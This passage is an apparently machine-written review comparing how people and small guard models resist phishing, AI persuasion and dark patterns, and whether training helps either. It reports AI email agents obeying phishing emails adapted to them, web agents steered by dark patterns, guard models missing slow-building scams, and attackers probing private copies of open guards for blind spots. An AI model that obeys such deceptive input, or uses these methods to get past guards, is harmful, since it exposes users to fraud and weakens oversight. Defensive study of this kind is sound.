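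Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested the same 182 adults, aged 18 to 90, in the laboratory and in the field. The laboratory task measured discernment by asking participants to rate how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of them phishing. In the field test, 60 simulated phishing emails arrived in participants' own inboxes over 30 days. This test measured only resistance, by recording whether people opened the emails, clicked on links or submitted information. Older participants did worse on both tests.

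The laboratory score had a correlation of −0.21 with the score at home, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in what people did there. Laboratory results in general may be a poor guide to behavior at home, because participants already know to look for phishing.

The study also linked vulnerability to weaker working memory in older people, but only among the 46 participants with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers tried seven measures of cognition, and the effect was barely statistically significant, so it needs repeating in a larger sample.

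Young people did worse in an earlier experiment by Gavett, Zhao and colleagues (2017), reported in *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*. They asked 193 adults to visit four websites, two of them fake, supposedly to judge the sites' style. Only 12 people declined to log in to the fake sites, all of them in the older group, aged 50 and over. But 47% of the older group said they would have behaved differently at home, compared with 19% of the younger group, so the laboratory setting may have influenced the result.

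Knowing about phishing offered little protection in that experiment. Of the 155 participants who had heard of it, 145 logged in to a fake site. Afterwards, 68 people reported that something had seemed suspicious. At least 56 of them had still logged in, although some may have become suspicious only when the researchers asked. Education predicted who reported suspicion, as did prior knowledge of phishing among older people. As with the phishing courses, knowledge affected people's behavior much less than their ability to notice a problem.

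Knowledge and intelligence look more useful when the task is explicitly to judge emails. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018), 150 psychology students rated how malicious 40 phishing and genuine emails seemed and chose whether to keep, delete or investigate each one. More intelligent students caught more phishing and wrongly deleted fewer genuine emails, so they were better at telling the two apart. Students who knew more about phishing caught more of it but didn't wrongly delete fewer genuine emails. Nearly all the students were around 20 and the emails posed no real risk, so the study can't show how much knowledge or intelligence would matter in an ordinary inbox.

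Less expertise therefore does seem to make people somewhat easier to deceive, but the link is weak in the tests closest to real life.

### Whether better models change more minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how persuasiveness depends on the model. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

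The table shows how many points several changes to the model or its instructions added on that scale. Post-training here means everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times more training computation, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
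| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size among models whose developers had post-trained them in different ways.

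Post-training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect grows by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in computation, so gaining those 3 points from size alone would take roughly 40 times as much computation. Even a small, cheap model may therefore be a very persuasive opponent. The strongest models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier, so current models may be more persuasive.

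Good evidence should change people's minds, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. Another model fact-checked the claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The study measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether they moved less when the claims were false.

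Comparisons with human persuaders also suggest that AI is a strong opponent, but one people can resist. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.530). A better model may still be more persuasive, because the average covers different models, instructions and settings.

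*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which Salvi and colleagues had 900 people interact with GPT-4 or with human persuaders. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than humans without it. The persuader and the information both differed, so this comparison can't show how much personalisation contributed. In a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation never added more than one point.

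Phishing studies measure deception more directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared emails from four sources by the share of recipients who clicked.

| Source of the email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI only matched the experts. The bigger change is in cost, because emails written by experts would be far more expensive to produce for a large audience.

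### Inoculation against manipulation

The best-known attempt to train people to resist persuasion in general is inoculation, in which they practise against weakened examples of manipulation. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. Komissarov (2026) explains in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that it has two parts. First, a warning makes people realise that someone could change their mind, which motivates them to defend themselves. Then they see a weak version of the opposing argument and practise answering it, which they can't do if they have only heard reasons for their own view.

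McGuire's inoculation protected a particular belief, while newer versions, often called prebunking, teach people to recognise manipulation techniques that recur across topics, such as emotional language or scapegoating. One research group showed 90-second prebunking videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users for roughly $0.05 per view, and those who watched became better at identifying manipulative content. Players of the browser game *Bad News* practise recognising such techniques by using them.

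Recognising a technique is a different skill from judging whether a claim is true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, and found that players had become no better at telling true news from false, but more likely to call any headline false, like the person in the third row of the invented example.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a larger reanalysis covering 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment, without making people more suspicious or more trusting overall. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped develop *Bad News*, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be useful. Still, the larger set of experiments deserves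 more weight than the original five studies.

The improvement appears to be small. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a separate meta-analysis, estimates the gain in discernment at 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 58% of untrained people. In a later *Correction* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers acknowledged that one of the studies was not a randomised trial, but leaving it out gave comparable results.

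Evidence that inoculation changes what people do with misinformation is less consistent. The same meta-analysis found no significant fall in people's intention to share it (average effect −0.35, interval −0.79 to 0.09). In a check on how much the result depended on particular studies, the estimate shrank to as little as −0.12, but the interval then excluded zero, so one unusual study may be obscuring a small benefit.

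In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested for discernment directly in a trial of 749 Americans and found it only in part. They taught some participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims and had them practise spotting the strategies in three claims, with feedback. The full version of the training also included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. All participants then rated the believability of 20 claims, 13 of them false and written by AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

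Discernment in this trial was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The full training raised discernment by 0.23 points compared with no training, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics and 0.04 points on familiar ones. Belief in true claims barely changed, so the training did not make people generally cynical.

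The result for unfamiliar topics is encouraging for non-experts, who can't rely on knowing the facts. But participants reported their familiarity with the topics after the training, which may have affected their answers. A smaller share of people also completed the strategy training than the other versions (85% against 92%), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

Any resistance people gain from inoculation may also fade. Neuroscience News reports an Oxford University study in which resistance depended on how well people remembered the training and lasted longer when they received reminders.

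### Fifteen minutes as a language model

LLMimic, a game released in April 2026, applies some of these ideas to AI persuaders. For about 15 minutes, the player acts as a language model in training. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, modeled the game's three stages on how developers train a chatbot. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then choose the better of two replies. Some of the examples involve manipulation, and players also write persuasive messages, so the game gives them practice with persuasion as well as a lesson about AI.

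The researchers recruited American adults online and randomly assigned them to play the game or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. The final sample had 141 players and 133 people in the control group. Each person then talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second, based on an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, asked for money without any specific cause. The third helped users book a hotel but promoted certain "featured" hotels.

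| Scenario | Persuaded, control group | Persuaded, LLMimic group |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| MakeMePay | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that the players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, after adjusting for the scenario and participants' backgrounds. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 66% lower, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. Without the adjustments, the 11-point difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios alone.

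The money was also imaginary, and participants knew it, though the researchers asked them to act as if it were real. People in the control group who gave to the charity pledged an average of $62.54, which suggests they were more generous than they would be with their own money. The game might have a larger or smaller effect when people have something to lose.

These results are stronger evidence that the game makes players resist persuasion than that it helps them judge it. Refusals rose about as much for the charity as for MakeMePay, and hotel bookings fell the most. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest from manipulative persuasion.

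The game reduced general trust in AI about as much as the video did. On a 7-point scale, trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, which watched the video. Both lessons covered AI's limitations, which may explain why both groups became more wary. The researchers did not ask specifically about trust in honest advice, so the drop in charity donations and hotel bookings is the closest evidence.

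Fan and colleagues also see some signs of discernment. Among people who paid, players gave the charity more than the control group did and gave the MakeMePay agent less ($43.18 against $60.82). But only 11 people in each group paid the MakeMePay agent, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and socially responsible, which the researchers count as a good sign because they class that scenario as ethical. This is debatable, since their analysis labelled 23.2% of the agent's sentences as biased information and another 15% as appeals to scarcity. The higher ratings may mean that players became worse at noticing subtle persuasion, even though fewer of them booked the hotels the agent promoted.

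It is also unclear why the game worked, if it did. Players scored 55.22 out of 70 on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, compared with 51.44 for the control group, but higher scorers were no harder to persuade. Players were also not significantly more likely to think they could prevent AI from influencing their decisions. Because the video differed from the game in content and format, the trial can't show whether role-playing, the persuasion examples or simply being active caused any effect.

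Fan and colleagues also conclude from the MakeMePay result that tests in which one AI tries to persuade another may overstate how easily people give in. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when GPT-4o played the target, but the same kind of request persuaded only 32.4% of the human control group. With 11 successes among 34 people, the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 51%, which is still below 57%. The size of the difference is uncertain because the conversations and stakes were not identical and OpenAI's figure is a maximum.

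### Phishing lessons tailored to the student

Another way to help non-experts is to teach each person about the attacks they receive. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, built a system called CyberGLA that scans a user's emails for signs of phishing. A language model then picks a matching lesson. Someone who gets a fake demand to verify a bank password, for example, would learn how attackers use urgency and fear.

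In a pilot published in August 2026, researchers divided 51 students at one American university into three groups. The students took a 25-question quiz after either half an hour of training or no training.

| Group | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGLA | 18 | 93.33 |
| Mimecast, a commercial course | 18 | 85.33 |
| No training | 15 | 82 |

The CyberGLA group got about two more questions right than the Mimecast group and about three more than the untrained group. Qu and colleagues describe the improvement as 20–25%, but the gain over the untrained group is about 14% based on these averages. They report no measure of spread or significance, and with groups this small, a few strong students could account for much of the difference.

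The quiz tested the students' knowledge, not whether they could resist phishing or tell it from legitimate email in an inbox. The researchers sent them no simulated phishing afterwards and did not test whether they remembered the lessons later. Because knowledge predicted behaviour poorly in earlier studies, the pilot justifies running a proper trial but not expecting fewer clicks.

### Training against a stronger persuader

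None of these experiments tested trained and untrained people against both a weak persuader and a strong one, so they can't show directly whether training reduces the strong persuader's advantage. Everyone in the LLMimic trial faced GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied the persuader but didn't train anyone to resist it.

In the phishing comparison, the click rate was 12% for the control emails and 54% for the AI-written ones. If training reduced the odds of clicking by 42%, as LLMimic appeared to reduce the odds of persuasion, the 54% would fall to roughly 41%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, and much larger than the one at UC San Diego Health, but trained people would still click on the AI-written emails more than three times as often as untrained people clicked on the control emails. To bring the rate down to 12%, training would have to reduce the odds of clicking by about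 88%.

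## How far the evidence about people carries over to small models

The workplace trials invite a pessimistic argument about guards:

1. A trained employee and a small guard are both weak defenders facing a more skilled deceiver.
2. Training barely helps the employee.
3. Therefore, training will barely help the guard.

The conclusion follows only if training fails to help employees because the deceiver is more skilled than they are. If it fails because they close the training page within seconds, there is no reason to expect it to fail for a guard model, which can't skip its training.

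### Weak in different ways

The employees in the phishing trials were not clearly less capable than their attacker. Many of the lures were ordinary simulated phishing emails, which most staff could probably have recognised if they had stopped to check. People rarely check, because most messages are honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) calls this habit a truth default, and cites research showing that professional experience, such as police work, does not significantly improve lie detection.

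In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers chatted by text for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked it out. Hindsight probably helped, but they seem to have missed the AI earlier more because they weren't suspicious than because they lacked evidence.

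The same researchers tested Llama Guard 3 on synthetic scam conversations. It flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2.0% of romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds trust for days before mentioning money. Even those few flags were false alarms about innocent remarks. The guard missed these scams because friendly messages don't break its rules, not because of misplaced trust or a heavy workload. To catch them, it would need different rules or training on whole conversations.

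### How much training each one gets

About 15,800 UC San Diego Health employees were in the groups assigned to embedded training. According to Ho and colleagues, 9,049 of them clicked on a lure and saw a training page at least once, so more than 40% never saw one. Few finished the lesson, and over eight months there was roughly one completed session for every four people. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of offering training, but much weaker evidence about the effect of completing it.

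Skipped lessons can't be the whole explanation, because the compulsory courses at the financial technology company had no detectable effect either. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of employees who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five simulations. They still failed more often than other employees afterward, but this is weak evidence against the course because they were worse to begin with.

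People tire and forget their training, but a guard model learns from every example its developer gives it and keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it. If it still lets too many attacks through, its operator can lower the threshold for flagging them the same day, while an employer can only ask staff to be more suspicious.

A guard model is also trained for a single task, while an employee has to spot phishing emails in the middle of other work. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters, trained to detect scam calls and predict what the scammer will say next. It did 13% better than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

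### Two results side by side

The measured gains from training differ enormously, as results from Howe and colleagues and the medical centre show.

| Defender | Attack success without training | With training | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers after five rounds of adversarial training, several tasks | Over 90% | Under 20% | Over 70 points | Over 78% |
| Employees at UC San Diego Health | 13.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 points | 12% |

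Perfect training could have lowered the employees' click rate by at most 13.8 points, so the figures don't show that models learn 40 times as much as people. Comparing relative reductions avoids that problem, but the two success rates still measure different things.

Howe and colleagues ran a separate attack on each text that the classifier had first labelled correctly. The medical centre made a single attempt with each email, using a fixed text. It counted every email it sent, including any that nobody opened. An attacker who could rewrite an email dozens of times for each employee, and who got a reply after every attempt, would surely have succeeded more than 13.8% of the time.

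The classifiers were also tested on the kind of attack they had trained on, while the lures at the medical centre kept changing. Training small classifiers only on random strings cut the main attack's success rate by about a fifth, which is much closer to the human result. Using that experiment in the top row would remove most of the contrast between classifiers and people.

Comparing failure rates can make models look far worse than people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares failure rates of 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations with rates above 97% for AI email agents. The figure for agents comes from configurations that the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail, and nobody had done the equivalent to the people.

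### The same deceptions for people and models

A few studies avoid some of these problems by showing people and models the same material. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, by Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a test of guards. The researchers wrote phishing and legitimate emails for a fictional company, mostly in pairs on the same topic, and kept 146 for analysis. Thirty people took a short interactive course and quiz on nine warning signs, then judged every email. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, much smaller than any language model, and tested them on emails held out from training.

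| Defender | Phishing caught | Share of flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People after the course | 74.7% | About 86% | 82.1% |
| Weakest classifier (text only) | 54.8% | 90.2% | 75.3% |
| Best classifier (text and listed features) | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% |

The best classifier was trained on only about 130 emails at a time, so a narrow model can evidently learn this task well from few examples, though the result depends heavily on the type of classifier. But its training emails came from the same writers and the same process as the test emails, which gave it an advantage the people didn't have. The study can't show what the course achieved, because it had no untrained group of people for comparison. It also didn't include an attacker who adapted, so it can't show how long the classifier's lead would last.

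Two other studies compare how people and AI agents that use websites respond to the same dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into something they didn't intend, such as buying an expensive extra that is already ticked. The agents are large general-purpose models, not guards. The studies disagree about whether people or agents are easier to fool.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns steered people in 31% of attempts and agents in 60% to 79%. But *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), which added dark patterns to 55 real shopping and service websites, found no detectable overall difference between people and agents. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided 62% to 68%. Nearly all the people and agents were fooled by hidden information, while hardly any fell for misleading button layouts.

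People fell for 31% and 32.5% of the designs in the two studies, but agents built on GPT-5 fell for 71% in one and 32% in the other. The agents' results may differ partly because Cuvin and colleagues tested their artificial designs on an agent and then made them harder, which could have tuned them to agents' weaknesses. That can't explain the whole gap, which was about as large on designs they had collected from real websites. The software connecting the model to the browser also differed. One comparison of people with models is not enough to settle which is the weaker defender.

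*DECEPTICON* also appears to show that larger models are easier to manipulate. Dark patterns steered a 3-billion-parameter model in 38.5% of attempts and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family in 73.7%. But the small model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. In about half of its attempts, it neither finished the task nor was steered by the dark pattern, so some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to do the task.

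People and models can also miss different attacks. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed people phishing pages that had got past automated detectors. People recognised those made by real criminals more often than ordinary phishing pages. Adding typos fooled the researchers' own detector but made a page more suspicious to people. An attack tuned to one kind of defender may therefore be a poor test of the other.

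### Where the analogy holds

The comparison with people is most useful as a warning about the limits of tests. For both people and small models, the result depends heavily on the quality of the attack, and good performance on familiar attacks is weak evidence of good performance on new ones.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six current AI models as email assistants. All six caught every phishing email in a sample from old public collections, but four did much worse on emails adapted to each model. Qwen3.7-Plus's failure score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed phishing, obedience to the email's request and sorting errors, rose from 0.12 on new but unadapted emails to 0.95 on adapted ones. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little, so this kind of failure is not inevitable.

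The 70 participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed a similar pattern. They rated real phishing emails from an existing collection as 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails. But they rated phishing emails that a language model had written using details from social media as 0.36 points less suspicious than the harmless ones. Passing a test on the older emails might therefore make a guard model or an employee seem better prepared than they are.

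Training can also make both people and guard models more suspicious without improving their judgement. People who played LLMimic became less likely to give money to a manipulative agent, but also less likely to give to a genuine charity. In the study by Winokur and colleagues, each extra warning sign, such as a link or urgent wording, made people more likely to catch a phishing email but cut their odds of correctly accepting a legitimate one by about 32%. GLiGuard seems to have a similar problem with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The problem is at least easy to detect in a guard, because a developer can hold the false-positive rate fixed and check whether the guard still catches more attacks.

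Awareness alone also seems to do little for people or models. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid such designs, much as a security course does. This reduced the designs' success by an average of 12%. Having a separate model point out the deceptive part of each page reduced it by 28.6%. This is similar to the result at the logistics company, where warnings on suspicious emails worked but training pages didn't.

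### Many employees, many copies of one guard

In some respects a workforce is a stronger defender than a small model, because no attacker could find a message that worked on every employee. The most successful phishing email at UC San Diego Health fooled only 31% of the people who received it. Over eight emails, 9.8% of employees clicked at least three times, and one person clicked on all eight.

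Copies of a guard don't vary the way people do. If one copy misses 5 of 100 attacks, those 5 will usually work against every copy with the same settings. If the guard is open, an attacker can find them by testing a private copy. An attacker who practised on employees would risk being reported after every email.

People can also consult two colleagues and go with the majority. If the three judge independently, at the rates Winokur and colleagues measured, the share of phishing caught would rise from 74.7% to 84%, and false alarms would fall from 11.2% to 3.5%. The actual benefit would be smaller, because some emails fool most people. Participants caught only 41.7% of phishing emails about building access, and a majority vote would catch even fewer of those. A majority vote among three copies of the same guard model would have no benefit.

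Operators can recover some of this variety by combining guards that make different mistakes, as Anthropic did with a probe and a text guard. They also have one advantage over employers, because once they train a guard against a weakness they can update every copy at once, while a lesson learned by one employee stays with that employee.

### An experiment that would test the analogy

None of these studies compares trained and untrained people and guard models against attackers of differing ability. An experiment that did so would use one set of new messages, half deceptive and half genuine, in matched pairs like the Nebulon emails. Four language models, ranging from a weak one to a frontier one, would write the deceptive messages under the same rules. Each would adapt half of its messages to people and half to guards, using the same number of practice attempts on defenders who take no further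 part in the experiment. Every person and every guard would then judge both the messages adapted to people and those adapted to guards.

The researchers would randomly assign people to a lesson on deception or an equally long lesson on something else, and make sure they finished it. They would test guard models of perhaps three sizes from one model family, each in three versions: without training on deception, trained on only the examples in the human lesson, and trained on thousands more. The second version would show whether guards learn more than people from the same material. The third would show how much of a guard's advantage comes from training on far more examples.

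Everyone would also rate their confidence, as the people in the Nebulon study did. Researchers could then set a threshold for people as they do for a guard, and compare the share of deceptive messages caught when each group wrongly flags, say, 10% of genuine ones. A limit of 0.1%, like Anthropic's, would be impractical because even 4,400 human judgements of genuine messages would contain only about four false alarms.

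The experiment would need about 1,090 judgements per group for each attacker to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed deceptions from 25% to 20%. With four attackers, each group would need roughly 4,400 judgements, or 110 people judging 40 deceptive messages each. The number of people needed would be higher in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A follow-up with simulated emails in people's own inboxes would also be necessary, because people are more alert in a test.

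The important result would be how the benefit of training changes as the attacker improves. If small guard models keep most of their benefit against the frontier model while people lose theirs, the workplace trials are a poor guide to how training affects guard models. If the benefit shrinks in the same way for both, even with the large dose of training, the pessimistic argument would be right about the attackers that matter most.
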